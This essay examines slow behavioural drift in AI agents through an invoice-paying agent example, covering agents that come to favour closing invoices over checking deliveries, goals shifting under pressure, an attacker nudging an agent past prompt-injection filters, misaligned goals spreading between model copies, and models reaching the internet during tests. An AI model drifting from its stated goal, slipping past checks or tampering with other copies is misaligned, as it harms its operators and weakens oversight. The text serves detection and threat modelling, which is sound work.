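When several agents share a task, one agent may treat another's output as fact. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's email and writes "delivery expected Friday", a second summarises this as "delivery on Friday", and a third reads the summary the following Monday, assumes the goods have arrived, and pays the supplier. None of them has made a large mistake, and the third has followed its instructions using the information it was given.

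The best-known figures for this kind of drift all come from simulations in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). Rath modelled 847 workflows in which teams of agents handled tasks such as database reports and financial research. In the model, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted teams completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable teams, and needed human help about three times as often.

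According to Rath's methods section, these results come from simulated workflows over simulated months. Readers could easily mistake them for measurements of working systems, because the limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of 18 months. The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorted teams into drifted and stable ones with an index that includes how often people had to intervene and how often the agents agreed, so teams with a poor score were bound to show more interventions and more conflicts.

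Most of the drift Rath describes makes an agent's work slower, wordier and less accurate. In one example, which comes closer to a changed goal, a financial agent gradually shifts its emphasis from risks to opportunities, though nobody asked it to.

Experiments with real models provide better evidence that one agent's output can mislead another. In the takeover tests by Menon and colleagues, the newer model inherited a weaker model's record and often continued in the same direction. Chen found a similar effect by having one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it acted on its own summaries, and in 53% when it acted on summaries written by DeepSeek's model. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference between one violation and eight is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that tests its paying agent alone would learn little about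 how the agent acts on another model's account of the facts.

### Changed parts

An agent's behaviour can also change because somebody changes one of its parts. A provider may update the model without changing its product name. The warehouse's software may start returning "no record" where it used to return "pending", so the invoice agent mistakes a delay for missing paperwork. A manager may add a sentence to the prompt.

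*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes an inventory of such parts that would include the model's version, the data used to fine-tune it, the system prompt, the initial contents of memory, every connected tool with its permissions, and the ordinary software packages. Companies that rent a closed model can't inspect its weights, so they would need a signed statement from the provider that links the model's name to a specific version.

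None of the experiments described above tested an agent before and after a provider's update, but Chen's tests give indirect evidence that a small replacement could matter. The model that wrote the summaries made more difference than the model that acted on them. With summaries by GLM-5.1, violations stayed between 7% and 13% whichever model was acting, while with summaries by the other two models they ranged from 33% to 93%. A software supplier could replace the summarising model without changing the acting model. If violations then rose, an operator who recorded only the acting model's version would not see why.

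An update can also improve behaviour, as the newer models' resistance to pressure shows. Strictly speaking, an update is a discrete change rather than drift. But when an agent has a dozen parts that each change every month or two, and each change affects the agent's behaviour only slightly, the updates become hard to tell from drift.

### A changed goal or worse work?

Much of the literature uses "drift" for any deterioration over time, including answers that become longer or less accurate. Ordinary quality checks should catch many of these problems but, as discussed earlier, can miss a changed goal.

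| Source | Where the findings come from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Real models in a simulated firm | The goal that the trades served |
| Menon and colleagues | Real models in a simulated firm and emergency room | The goal served, for some models; for others, possibly only execution |
| Chen | Real models on staged tasks | A limit disappeared; the goal stayed the same |
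| *Layered Mutability* | One preliminary run | The output, for reasons that remain unclear |
| Lam and colleagues | Concepts and a proof | Stored facts and habits, and in theory goals |
| Rath | Simulated agents | Mostly the quality of the work |

Even the first two rows concern goals only in a limited sense. The goals came from a prompt, and Arike and colleagues make no claim about what went on inside the models. They asked each agent at the end of a run which goal it was following, and the models that drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. That fits the sense of "misaligned objective" used here, but it doesn't show that a model had acquired a lasting goal of its own. A fresh session would presumably have removed the change.

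### Does drift keep growing?

If drift grew without limit, every long-running agent would eventually become useless or dangerous. As evidence of such drift, people might cite the estimate in *A Systematic Survey* that behaviour diverges markedly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey attributes this order-of-magnitude figure to simulations by Lam and colleagues, but the paper it cites instead offers a conceptual framework, a proof based on assumptions, and hypotheses for others to test. The number may come from another version of the paper. Even then, the result would be about simulated agents, and companies shouldn't plan their audits around it.

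Lam and colleagues' proof assumes that each update to an agent's memory adds an error of at most ε, so the total error after *T* updates is at most *T* × ε. If the agent checks its memory against an unalterable log of the original observations after every *N* updates, and each check repairs nearly all the accumulated error, the total stays below roughly *N* × ε however long the agent runs.

This sets an upper limit on drift, but the actual amount may be smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If 100 updates each moved a memory one unit up or down at random, it would typically end about ten units from where it began. It would end 100 units away only if every update moved it in the same direction, as in the spicy food example. How far a particular agent drifts therefore depends largely on whether something pushes its errors in one direction. For the invoice agent, a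 count of closed invoices might do this.

Rath's simulated agents drifted faster as time passed. But in *Drift No More?*, a study of real models in conversations with many turns, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. They measured drift by how far a model's predictions of the next word differed from those of a reference model that kept to the goal. Simple reminders of the goal reduced this difference.

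They explain this as a balance between random disturbances and a force that pulls the model back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each turn adds one unit of drift and the instructions remove a fifth of whatever has built up. Drift then levels off at five units. If the instructions remove only a twentieth, it levels off at 20.

This is good evidence against the idea that models inevitably drift as a conversation gets longer, but it is less reassuring about the other routes. If the pull comes from instructions that are still in the context, compaction can remove it, and a false note in memory can pull the agent the wrong way. Replacing a tool can change the agent's behaviour however long the conversation is. Drift that levels off can also be expensive. If the invoice agent settled at waiving 6% of delivery records instead of 3%, and the share of bad waivers stayed the same, the company's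 loss would double to $4,800 a month.

### Why the remaining drift may be the hidden kind

Operators notice some of the drift in their agents' behaviour and correct it. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, argues on its blog that if operators correct only the drift they can see, the rest accumulates over time.

Suppose ten small changes enter the invoice agent's notes and prompts each month, and the company notices and reverses five of them. After a year, 60 of the 120 changes remain, all unnoticed. Every monthly review has gone well, because the company reversed every change it found. This can happen without the agent hiding anything. The company has selected for changes it doesn't notice, just as it earlier selected for speed, by keeping whatever passed its checks.

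The argument depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- Changes must persist until somebody corrects them. They will if they sit in a memory or an edited prompt, but a pattern in one session's context disappears when the session ends.
- Corrections must be narrow. If the company responds to every visible fault by restoring the agent's original memory and prompt, it removes the hidden changes along with the visible ones.
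- Hidden changes must not cancel out or level off, as drift did in the conversations that Dongre and colleagues studied.
- Some of the hidden changes must do harm. Many may be invisible precisely because they make no difference to anything the company cares about.

The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. Sixty hidden changes might include a new date format and a habit of greeting suppliers by their first names. But the company reviews its agent for things such as speed and complaints, and that review would miss a habit of paying for goods that never arrived as easily as it would miss the new date format. Whether a change is hidden depends on what the company checks. If it began to compare payments with deliveries, the payment habit would join the half of the changes that it corrects.

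None of the experiments above tested this argument. It is a reason to expect clean reviews to become less informative as an agent ages, if its memory and prompts carry over from month to month. It gives no estimate of how much harm has built up, and a long run of clean reviews is not in itself a bad sign.

### Drift that an outsider causes

Drift can happen in all these ways without an attacker, but an attacker can also use them. AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks on agents, shows that an outsider can move an agent away from its objective in a series of small steps. Chen showed that an outsider who controls some of what an agent reads can make the summary more likely to omit a rule.

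The experiments on goal drift already make it hard to distinguish an attack from ordinary pressure. Arike and colleagues wrote their stakeholder emails to push the agent off course, and call the pressure adversarial. But a real pension trustee who was unhappy with the fund's returns could send much the same email in good faith, and the agent's trades might change in the same way.

A supplier might send the invoice agent a polite note with every late receipt, saying that the goods have arrived and thanking the company for its flexibility. After thirty such notes, the agent routinely waives its checks on that supplier. The supplier may have been honest and disorganised, or may have been preparing the agent to accept a large invoice for goods it would never deliver. No single note contains a hidden instruction, so a prompt-injection filter would find nothing, and the agent's log would show the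 same slow rise in waivers in both cases.

This makes it harder to apply definitions that depend on whether an attacker directed the agent, such as the one in the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. The earlier argument about attribution also applies to slow changes. To tell an attack from an accident here, an investigator would have to look beyond the agent, at who sent the notes and whether the goods arrived.

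## What would a threat model for slow drift have to contain?

The conventional threat table for the invoice agent lists what could go wrong, how it could happen, what it would harm and what the operator does about it. Those columns suit a stolen key, since a payment made with one is wrong on the day it happens. They are less suited to a slow rise in waivers, because no single week looks wrong. To catch that rise, the company has to decide beforehand what baseline to compare against, over what period, and how much change is too much.

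A row for drift therefore needs more entries than a row for theft. The company might fill it in as follows. The numbers here and in the next example are invented.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Written purpose | Pay what the company owes; waive the delivery record only if a carrier's note or a warehouse email shows that the goods arrived |
| Route of drift | Notes that the agent keeps on suppliers; prompts that the company selects by counting closed invoices |
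| Time span | One year, with a check every week |
| Measured quantity | Waived delivery records per week |
| Frozen reference | 8 a week, from a period that an auditor checked |
| Alarm rule | A cumulative sum above 14, with a false alarm about once in 930 weeks |
| Limit on cumulative loss | 130 waivers a quarter, after which people decide |
| State to roll back to | January's prompt, memory, tools and model version |
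| Owner | The head of internal audit, whose pay doesn't depend on closing invoices fast |

### Purpose, route and time span

The written purpose has to be specific enough for someone to notice a departure from it. "Waive the delivery record when sensible" fits a waiver rate of 7% as well as one of 2%. If the purpose names the evidence that justifies a waiver, an auditor can check each file for that evidence.

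The route lists the changes that can carry over from one week to the next, which here are the agent's notes and the edited prompts. It therefore also shows what a later repair has to cover.

The time span sets the slowest change the company intends to catch. Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a week and waives the delivery record on 2% of them, and that the rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. After a year the rate is 7.2%, and the agent has granted about 550 more waivers than it would have at the original rate. The company needs records that cover at least the whole time span. CERT-In's 180 days of logs would cover only half of that year, but the company could keep the weekly totals for longer at almost no cost.

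### What to measure, and against what

At the original rate, the agent grants an average of 8 waivers a week, but the count varies by chance even if the agent doesn't change. If each invoice has an independent 2% chance of a waiver, the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8, so weeks with 5 or 11 waivers are ordinary.

Waivers are easy to count because the payment system already logs them. Researchers at Princeton University suggest looking for similar signals in agents generally, such as a change in how often an agent calls each of its tools. They list this as a subject for research and don't claim to know which signals predict a failure.

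The company should freeze the reference at 8 and not recalculate it as new weeks come in. An auditor should also check the waivers from the reference period, because the comparison detects only changes in the agent's behaviour. If the agent already favoured speed in January, January's rate includes the bad waivers, and the agent will never set off an alarm if it carries on in the same way.

### Three ways to read the same counts

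Once the drift starts, the expected count in week *t* is 8 + 0.4*t*. A manager who compares each week with the one before is looking for a rise of 0.4 waivers. The difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of about 4 (2.8 × √2), ten times that rise, so she could make this comparison every week for a year without detecting the drift.

A fixed limit works better. Engineers often set the limit three standard deviations above the average, here at 8 + 3 × 2.8 = 16.4, and investigate any week above it. They call this a Shewhart chart. According to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010), such charts detect medium and large shifts quickly but are insensitive to small ones. In this example the expected count reaches 16.4 in week 21, after about 92 extra waivers.

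The limit is slow to detect drift because it is applied to each week separately. Ten weeks in a row with 13 waivers would be extraordinary for an agent that averages 8, but none of those weeks would exceed the limit of 16.4.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM chart, adds the weeks together. It keeps a running total *S* that starts at zero. Each week the company adds the new count *x*, then subtracts the reference of 8 and an allowance of 1.4 for ordinary variation. If the result is negative, it sets *S* back to zero:

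*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − 8 − 1.4)

The company investigates when *S* rises above 14, which is five standard deviations. The allowance is half a standard deviation. Suppose the first five counts are 9, 12, 11, 7 and 13. The 9 leaves *S* at zero because it is less than 9.4. The 12 raises *S* to 2.6, the 11 raises it to 4.2, the 7 lowers it to 1.8, and the 13 raises it to 5.4. If the agent hasn't changed, *S* will keep returning to zero, whereas small excesses that persist add up.

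If every count equals its expected value, the drift looks like this:

| Week | Expected waivers | *S* | Extra waivers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 11 | 12.4 | 12.8 | 26 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 31 |

The chart crosses its alarm level in week 12, after about 31 extra waivers, compared with 92 under the fixed limit. If all the extra waivers were for goods that never arrived, at $800 each, the company would have lost about $25,000 instead of $74,000. If only one in twenty was for goods that never arrived, the loss would be about $1,200 instead of $3,700.

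This is a standard use of the method. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a manual page for statistics software, recommends such charts for shifts that occur over time, "such as a gradual drift". *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that, on escalator maintenance records, a cumulative chart had gone well past its alarm level by the sixteenth observation, while a Shewhart chart never signalled. The cumulative chart was the paper's own design, so this isn't a neutral test, but the paper's explanation, that a chart relying on isolated large deviations can't accumulate evidence of small ones, also applies to the invoice agent.

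### How much of the lead survives chance?

The estimates of week 12 for the cumulative chart and week 21 for the fixed limit treat every count as equal to its average. Real counts vary, and one high week can set off either alarm early. This speeds up the fixed limit more. With the variation included, the fixed limit has about an even chance of having gone off by week 12, and the cumulative chart by about week 10.

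That comparison favors the fixed limit, which also gives more false alarms. Without any drift, a count of 17 or more occurs about once in 300 weeks. If the company waited for a count of 18, false alarms would fall to about one in 700 weeks, and the even chance would move to week 14. At a similar rate of false alarms, the cumulative chart's typical lead is about four weeks rather than nine, which saves about 20 waivers.

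Statisticians have compared the two methods on this kind of problem for decades. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) studies five types of chart on a process whose average moves steadily. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) examines a newer type of chart and concludes that for any version of it, a simpler cumulative sum chart performs as well or better. A company with a single agent could reasonably settle for a fixed limit, which is easier to set up and explain. The largest improvement comes from no longer using last week as the reference, and a more elaborate method would add little.

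### The price of an alarm

Any alarm rule will sometimes go off by chance, and the company should know how often before adopting one. SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), another software manual, tabulates the average number of observations before a cumulative chart signals. For the allowance and alarm level used here, the average is 931 when nothing has changed, so one agent would cause a false alarm about once every 18 years.

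For an operator with 1,000 such agents, however, that means about one false alarm a week. Somebody has to investigate each of them, and after fifty that led nowhere, the investigator may stop looking closely. The operator can raise the alarm level, at the cost of a delay:

| Alarm level | Average weeks until a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a lasting rise of 2.8 waivers a week |
|---|---|---|
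| 11.2 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 931 | 10.4 |
| 16.8 | 2,553 | 12.4 |

Each step adds about two weeks of delay and makes false alarms roughly 2.7 times rarer. That would be worthwhile for the operator with 1,000 agents but perhaps not for the company with one.

The manual's figures assume that the counts follow a normal distribution, but counts of rare events have a longer upper tail. A rough correction reduces the average time between false alarms from 931 weeks per agent to about 550, or nearly two false alarms a week across 1,000 agents. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides free software with separate functions for counts and for averages that drift, so an operator need not rely on this rough figure.

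An error in the reference matters more. If the agent's true average is 8.7 waivers a week and the company has recorded 8, the expected time until a false alarm falls from 931 weeks to 142. An error of that size is quite likely with ten weeks of data and much less likely with a year of data. But a new agent has no such history, and drift during that year would distort the reference.

Some research on drift in agents doesn't measure error rates. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes measuring how strongly each message in an exchange shapes the next one, but states that no alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay was tested. The measure might turn out to be a good one, but an operator couldn't yet put it in the row, because nobody knows how often it would raise a false alarm.

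### When the invoices change

The cumulative chart counts waivers, which depend on the invoices as well as the agent. If a new supplier that never sends receipts adds four justified waivers a week, *S* rises by about 2.6 a week and crosses 14 in the sixth week. But if the warehouse gets better at recording deliveries, fewer invoices need a waiver, which may hide an agent that has become more lenient.

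Separate charts for each type of supplier would help a little, but a fixed set of test tasks would help more. The company could write 200 invoices once and, every month, give them to a copy of the agent with the live agent's current prompt, memory and tools. Because the invoices stay the same, any change in the results beyond chance comes from the agent or its parts. Using a copy keeps the test invoices out of the live agent's memory.

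Test tasks can also focus on borderline cases, where a change is easiest to see. Suppose in January the agent waives the record on 20% of the 200 test invoices, or 40, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If drift raises the rate to 30%, the next test should give about 60 waivers. That is 3.5 standard deviations above January's result, so a single run could be enough to detect drift that would take months to detect from the weekly counts.

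The Princeton researchers recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals for a related reason. Model providers release updates often, and a newer model isn't always more reliable. But the agent may behave differently if the test invoices look artificial. The test set also becomes outdated, because the company's real suppliers and paperwork change while the test invoices don't. And if the people who edit the prompt can see the test results, they will tend to keep whichever prompt passes, even if it is lenient with invoices unlike those in the test. The row's owner should keep the test set away from them.

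### When the agent drifts in some other way

If the agent switched from waivers to flimsy proof of delivery, *S* would stay near zero while the losses continued.

Averaging many measures into one index can hide a large change in one of them. Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index that takes a weighted average of twelve measures, including tool use, answer length and how often people intervene. It uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the reference and signals drift when the index, which is 1 for perfect stability, stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. No measure has a weight above 10%, so if one fell from perfect stability to zero while the other eleven stayed perfect, the index would still be at least 0.90. An agent that changed only the kind of proof it accepted would therefore set off no alarm. The company would do better to chart a few important quantities separately, though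 each additional chart would add false alarms.

Hafez and colleagues list what different monitoring methods may miss. A monitor that checks declared rules can miss changes the rules don't mention. One that compares an agent with samples of its healthy behaviour can miss drift in situations the samples don't cover. Any monitor can have this problem, because somebody has to choose what it measures and the agent may change in some other respect.

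Random audits by people depend less on that choice, because the auditor doesn't have to guess how the agent went wrong. Suppose the agent starts paying for undelivered goods on 1% of its invoices, always accepting flimsy proof of delivery and never using a waiver. An auditor who picks 20 payments at random each week and compares them with the warehouse's records has an 18% chance of finding a bad one in any week, and a 91% chance within 12 weeks. She should still sample from the waivers, as advised earlier, if the worry is about waivers, but she should also spend some of her time on payments that nobody suspects.

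An audit can cover only the records that reach the auditor. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the internet during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained an incident from January, which Anthropic didn't find until August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out, and the wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. The invoice company's auditor could avoid the first search's mistake by drawing her sample from the bank's list of outgoing payments instead of a list someone assembled for her.

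### When every copy changes together

An operator with many copies of one agent can compare them and investigate any that stand out. This can catch a copy that picks up a bad note, but it misses drift caused by a model update that all the copies receive. If a thousand agents each move from 8 waivers to 12, they all still look normal compared with one another.

Comparing all the copies with a frozen reference solves this, and adding their counts makes a shared drift easier to detect. Ten copies with 400 invoices each should grant a total of 80 waivers a week, with a standard deviation of about 9. If all ten drift as before, the total rises by 4 a week. That rise is ten times as large as for one agent, while the noise is only about three times as large. A cumulative chart of the total, with its allowance and alarm level scaled to match, would reach the alarm level in week 6 on the expected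 path instead of week 12. The operator would still need individual charts, because a drift in one copy would barely move the total.

False alarms across many copies may also arrive unevenly, even if they average one a week. A postal strike that delays receipts everywhere could set off hundreds in the same week, so whoever answers them should first look for a common cause.

### When the reference moves too

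Businesses change, so a reference from January will eventually be out of date. Recalculating it automatically, for example as the average of the previous four weeks, keeps it current but can hide slow drift, because the average rises along with the agent's waivers. If waivers rise by 0.4 a week, each week's count is about 1.0 above the four-week average. That is less than the allowance of 1.4, so on the expected path *S* stays at zero for as long as the drift continues.

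A longer average absorbs less of the drift. With an eight-week average, the gap is 1.8, so *S* rises by 0.4 a week and takes most of a year to reach 14.

The company needs a way to change the reference that isn't automatic. It could require the owner to record a reason, such as the new supplier without receipts, and to have an auditor check a sample of recent waivers before accepting a new figure. It should also keep the old references and have someone occasionally check the total change, because four changes of 1.5 waivers, each reasonable on its own, would take the reference from 8 to 14.

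### Limiting the loss

Unlike charts, tests and audits, a limit on cumulative loss doesn't depend on somebody detecting the drift. Suppose the agent may grant up to 130 waivers in a quarter, after which every invoice with a missing delivery record goes to a person. At the original rate it would grant 104, give or take 10, so the limit would rarely inconvenience honest suppliers.

Under the steady drift in the example, the agent would reach the limit of 130 waivers in the thirteenth week of the first quarter, in the ninth week of the second, and earlier still in later quarters. The year's total would be 520 waivers instead of about 970, which is 104 above the normal 416 instead of about 550. At $800 each, the most the company could lose through the extra waivers would fall from about $440,000 to about $83,000. The limit would work even if nobody noticed the drift or knew its cause, and it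 would work just as well against a hijacked agent.

The limit has to be on the total because each payment is small. A limit that counts only waivers would miss payments approved on flimsy proof. To cover both, the company could instead limit the total value of paid invoices that have no matching record in the warehouse's own system.

The limit can drift as well. By the end of a busy quarter, honest suppliers will be waiting for their money while a clerk works through the queue, so the finance director may raise the limit to 145, then to 160. Each increase will have a good reason. The row should list who may raise the limit and what evidence they need. That evidence should come from an audit of recent waivers rather than from the length of the queue.

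### Rolling back

When an alarm proves to be real, the company needs a working state to return to. That state should include every component that can cause drift, because restoring the old prompt won't undo a change that came through the agent's notes or a tool update. A company that rents its model may find that the provider has withdrawn the earlier version. It would then have to test the nearest available version as if it were a new agent.

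The company should copy the drifted agent before it restores the old one, because an investigator may need the notes to find out whether a supplier planted them. It should also change whatever caused the drift. If the company keeps choosing prompts by the number of closed invoices, the restored agent will probably drift the same way again.

Rath suggests milder remedies, such as adding examples of the agent's early decisions to its prompt as drift increases. In his simulations this reduced drift by about 70%, but it would help a real agent only if those early decisions were good.

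Restoring the agent doesn't bring back the money. The Princeton researchers call rollback and undo mechanisms "especially critical" where no person checks an agent's output before it takes effect, but a bank transfer is hard to undo. The company would have to recheck the waivers granted since the drift began, which in the example means about 127 waivers over 12 weeks, or some 32 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The chart gives only a rough idea of where to start. *S* was last at zero in week 3, but the drift began in week 1, so the auditor should start somewhat before the last zero.

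The owner has to decide whether an alarm is worth investigating, whether the reference may change, and when to suspend the agent, and so needs the authority to stop it. An owner who can only write to the finance department may see *S* rise past 14 and keep rising without being able to stop the agent.

### What safety engineering offers

The car industry has a standard for harm that occurs when every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers risks from gaps in a system's specification or limits on what the system can do. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. One example in ISO 21448 is a cruise control whose incomplete specification lets the car follow too closely. The invoice agent has the same kind of problem if nobody has specified how much proof it needs before it pays.

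Several of the standard's ideas correspond to entries in the row. ISO uses "triggering condition" for the circumstances that set off the harmful behaviour, and notes that several conditions can "gradually happen" before the harm occurs. An "acceptance criterion" states how much risk is tolerable, for example one accident in a given number of kilometres. The invoice company's equivalent would be a number of bad payments per 10,000 invoices. The 2022 edition added a clause on what to do after a system goes into use, such as monitoring incidents on the road.

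The Princeton researchers cite the standard's 2019 edition in their filing and describe its subject as "directly analogous" to the failures of unreliable agents. The analogy is good for an agent that makes errors but weaker for one that drifts or pursues the wrong objective. A car's braking software usually stays the same as conditions build up gradually around it, whereas the invoice agent's own notes change. Once engineers have corrected an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car, it won't look for another way to stop the vehicle, but an agent that favours speed may look for another way to close the invoice.

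The car industry uses separate methods for accidents and attacks but lists their causes together. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and people who want to keep accidents and attacks apart could cite this as a precedent. But a carmaker has to deal with both, and ISO lists attacks next to functional insufficiencies in a single table of what can cause a hazardous event. A company could similarly give drift its own row, with its own entries, in its existing threat model.

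The standard defines an unreasonable risk as one that people would judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition makes sense for cars, which can kill strangers, but it is less useful to a security team. If a loss falls only on the company, the finance director can decide how much is acceptable without settling a moral question.

### What developers' risk reports cover

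AI developers publish assessments of what their models might do, so these are a natural place to look for something like the row. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the non-profit Redwood Research, reviews one document from each of five companies for coverage of a specific form of drift. In this form, a model passes its tests before release, some copies then adopt a misaligned goal while in use, and the goal spreads to other copies.

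| Company | Document | What Redwood Research found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos risk report | Discusses misalignment that spreads during deployment |
| Meta | Muse Spark safety report | Assesses the overall risk of losing control, but not spread |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card | No substantive analysis, but relevant evidence, for instance about monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of losing control |
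| xAI | Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of losing control |

Redwood Research describes several ways a goal could spread between copies of a model. Copies might pass it on through a shared codebase or text on the internet. A capable copy might also tamper with other copies' instructions or the servers they run on. Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a trait that spread in use. Redwood Research considers the dangerous version "quite unlikely right now" because current models are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and concealment, but it expects the risk to grow.

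This concern is more dramatic than a rising number of waivers. The invoice agent's habit isn't a plan, and it can cost money without spreading. But the weaknesses Redwood Research found would matter for the row too. Redwood praises Anthropic's analysis of spread, then points out that the report's later sections, including the overall risk assessment, don't refer to it. For the row's route, Redwood asks Anthropic to add a separate pathway for spread between copies. For its time span, Redwood asks Anthropic to consider how stable a model's motivations remain instead of assuming that they stay as they were at the start of deployment.

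Redwood Research also examines whether a developer could argue instead that earlier models caused no trouble of this kind and the next one is only slightly more capable. It finds this argument somewhat reasonable for a single step but inadequate for a series of them, because rising capability would eventually make the spread possible. The manager who compares each week's waivers with the previous week's makes the same mistake.

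Anthropic's newer *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides misalignment into pervasive and context-dependent kinds and makes its argument in eight claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. None of the eight claims explicitly covers spread during deployment, although a goal that appears only in some deployed copies could count as context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the company also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". That is a comparison over time, as the row requires, but two ratings in words can't show how fast the risk is changing.

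Outsiders have begun to check such reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though they say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. They expect different terms in future. A reviewer with only the report can test a developer's reasoning but can't check the data behind it. Similarly, an auditor who saw only the invoice company's chart, and not its payments, could confirm that *S* had stayed below 14 but couldn't tell whether the goods had arrived.
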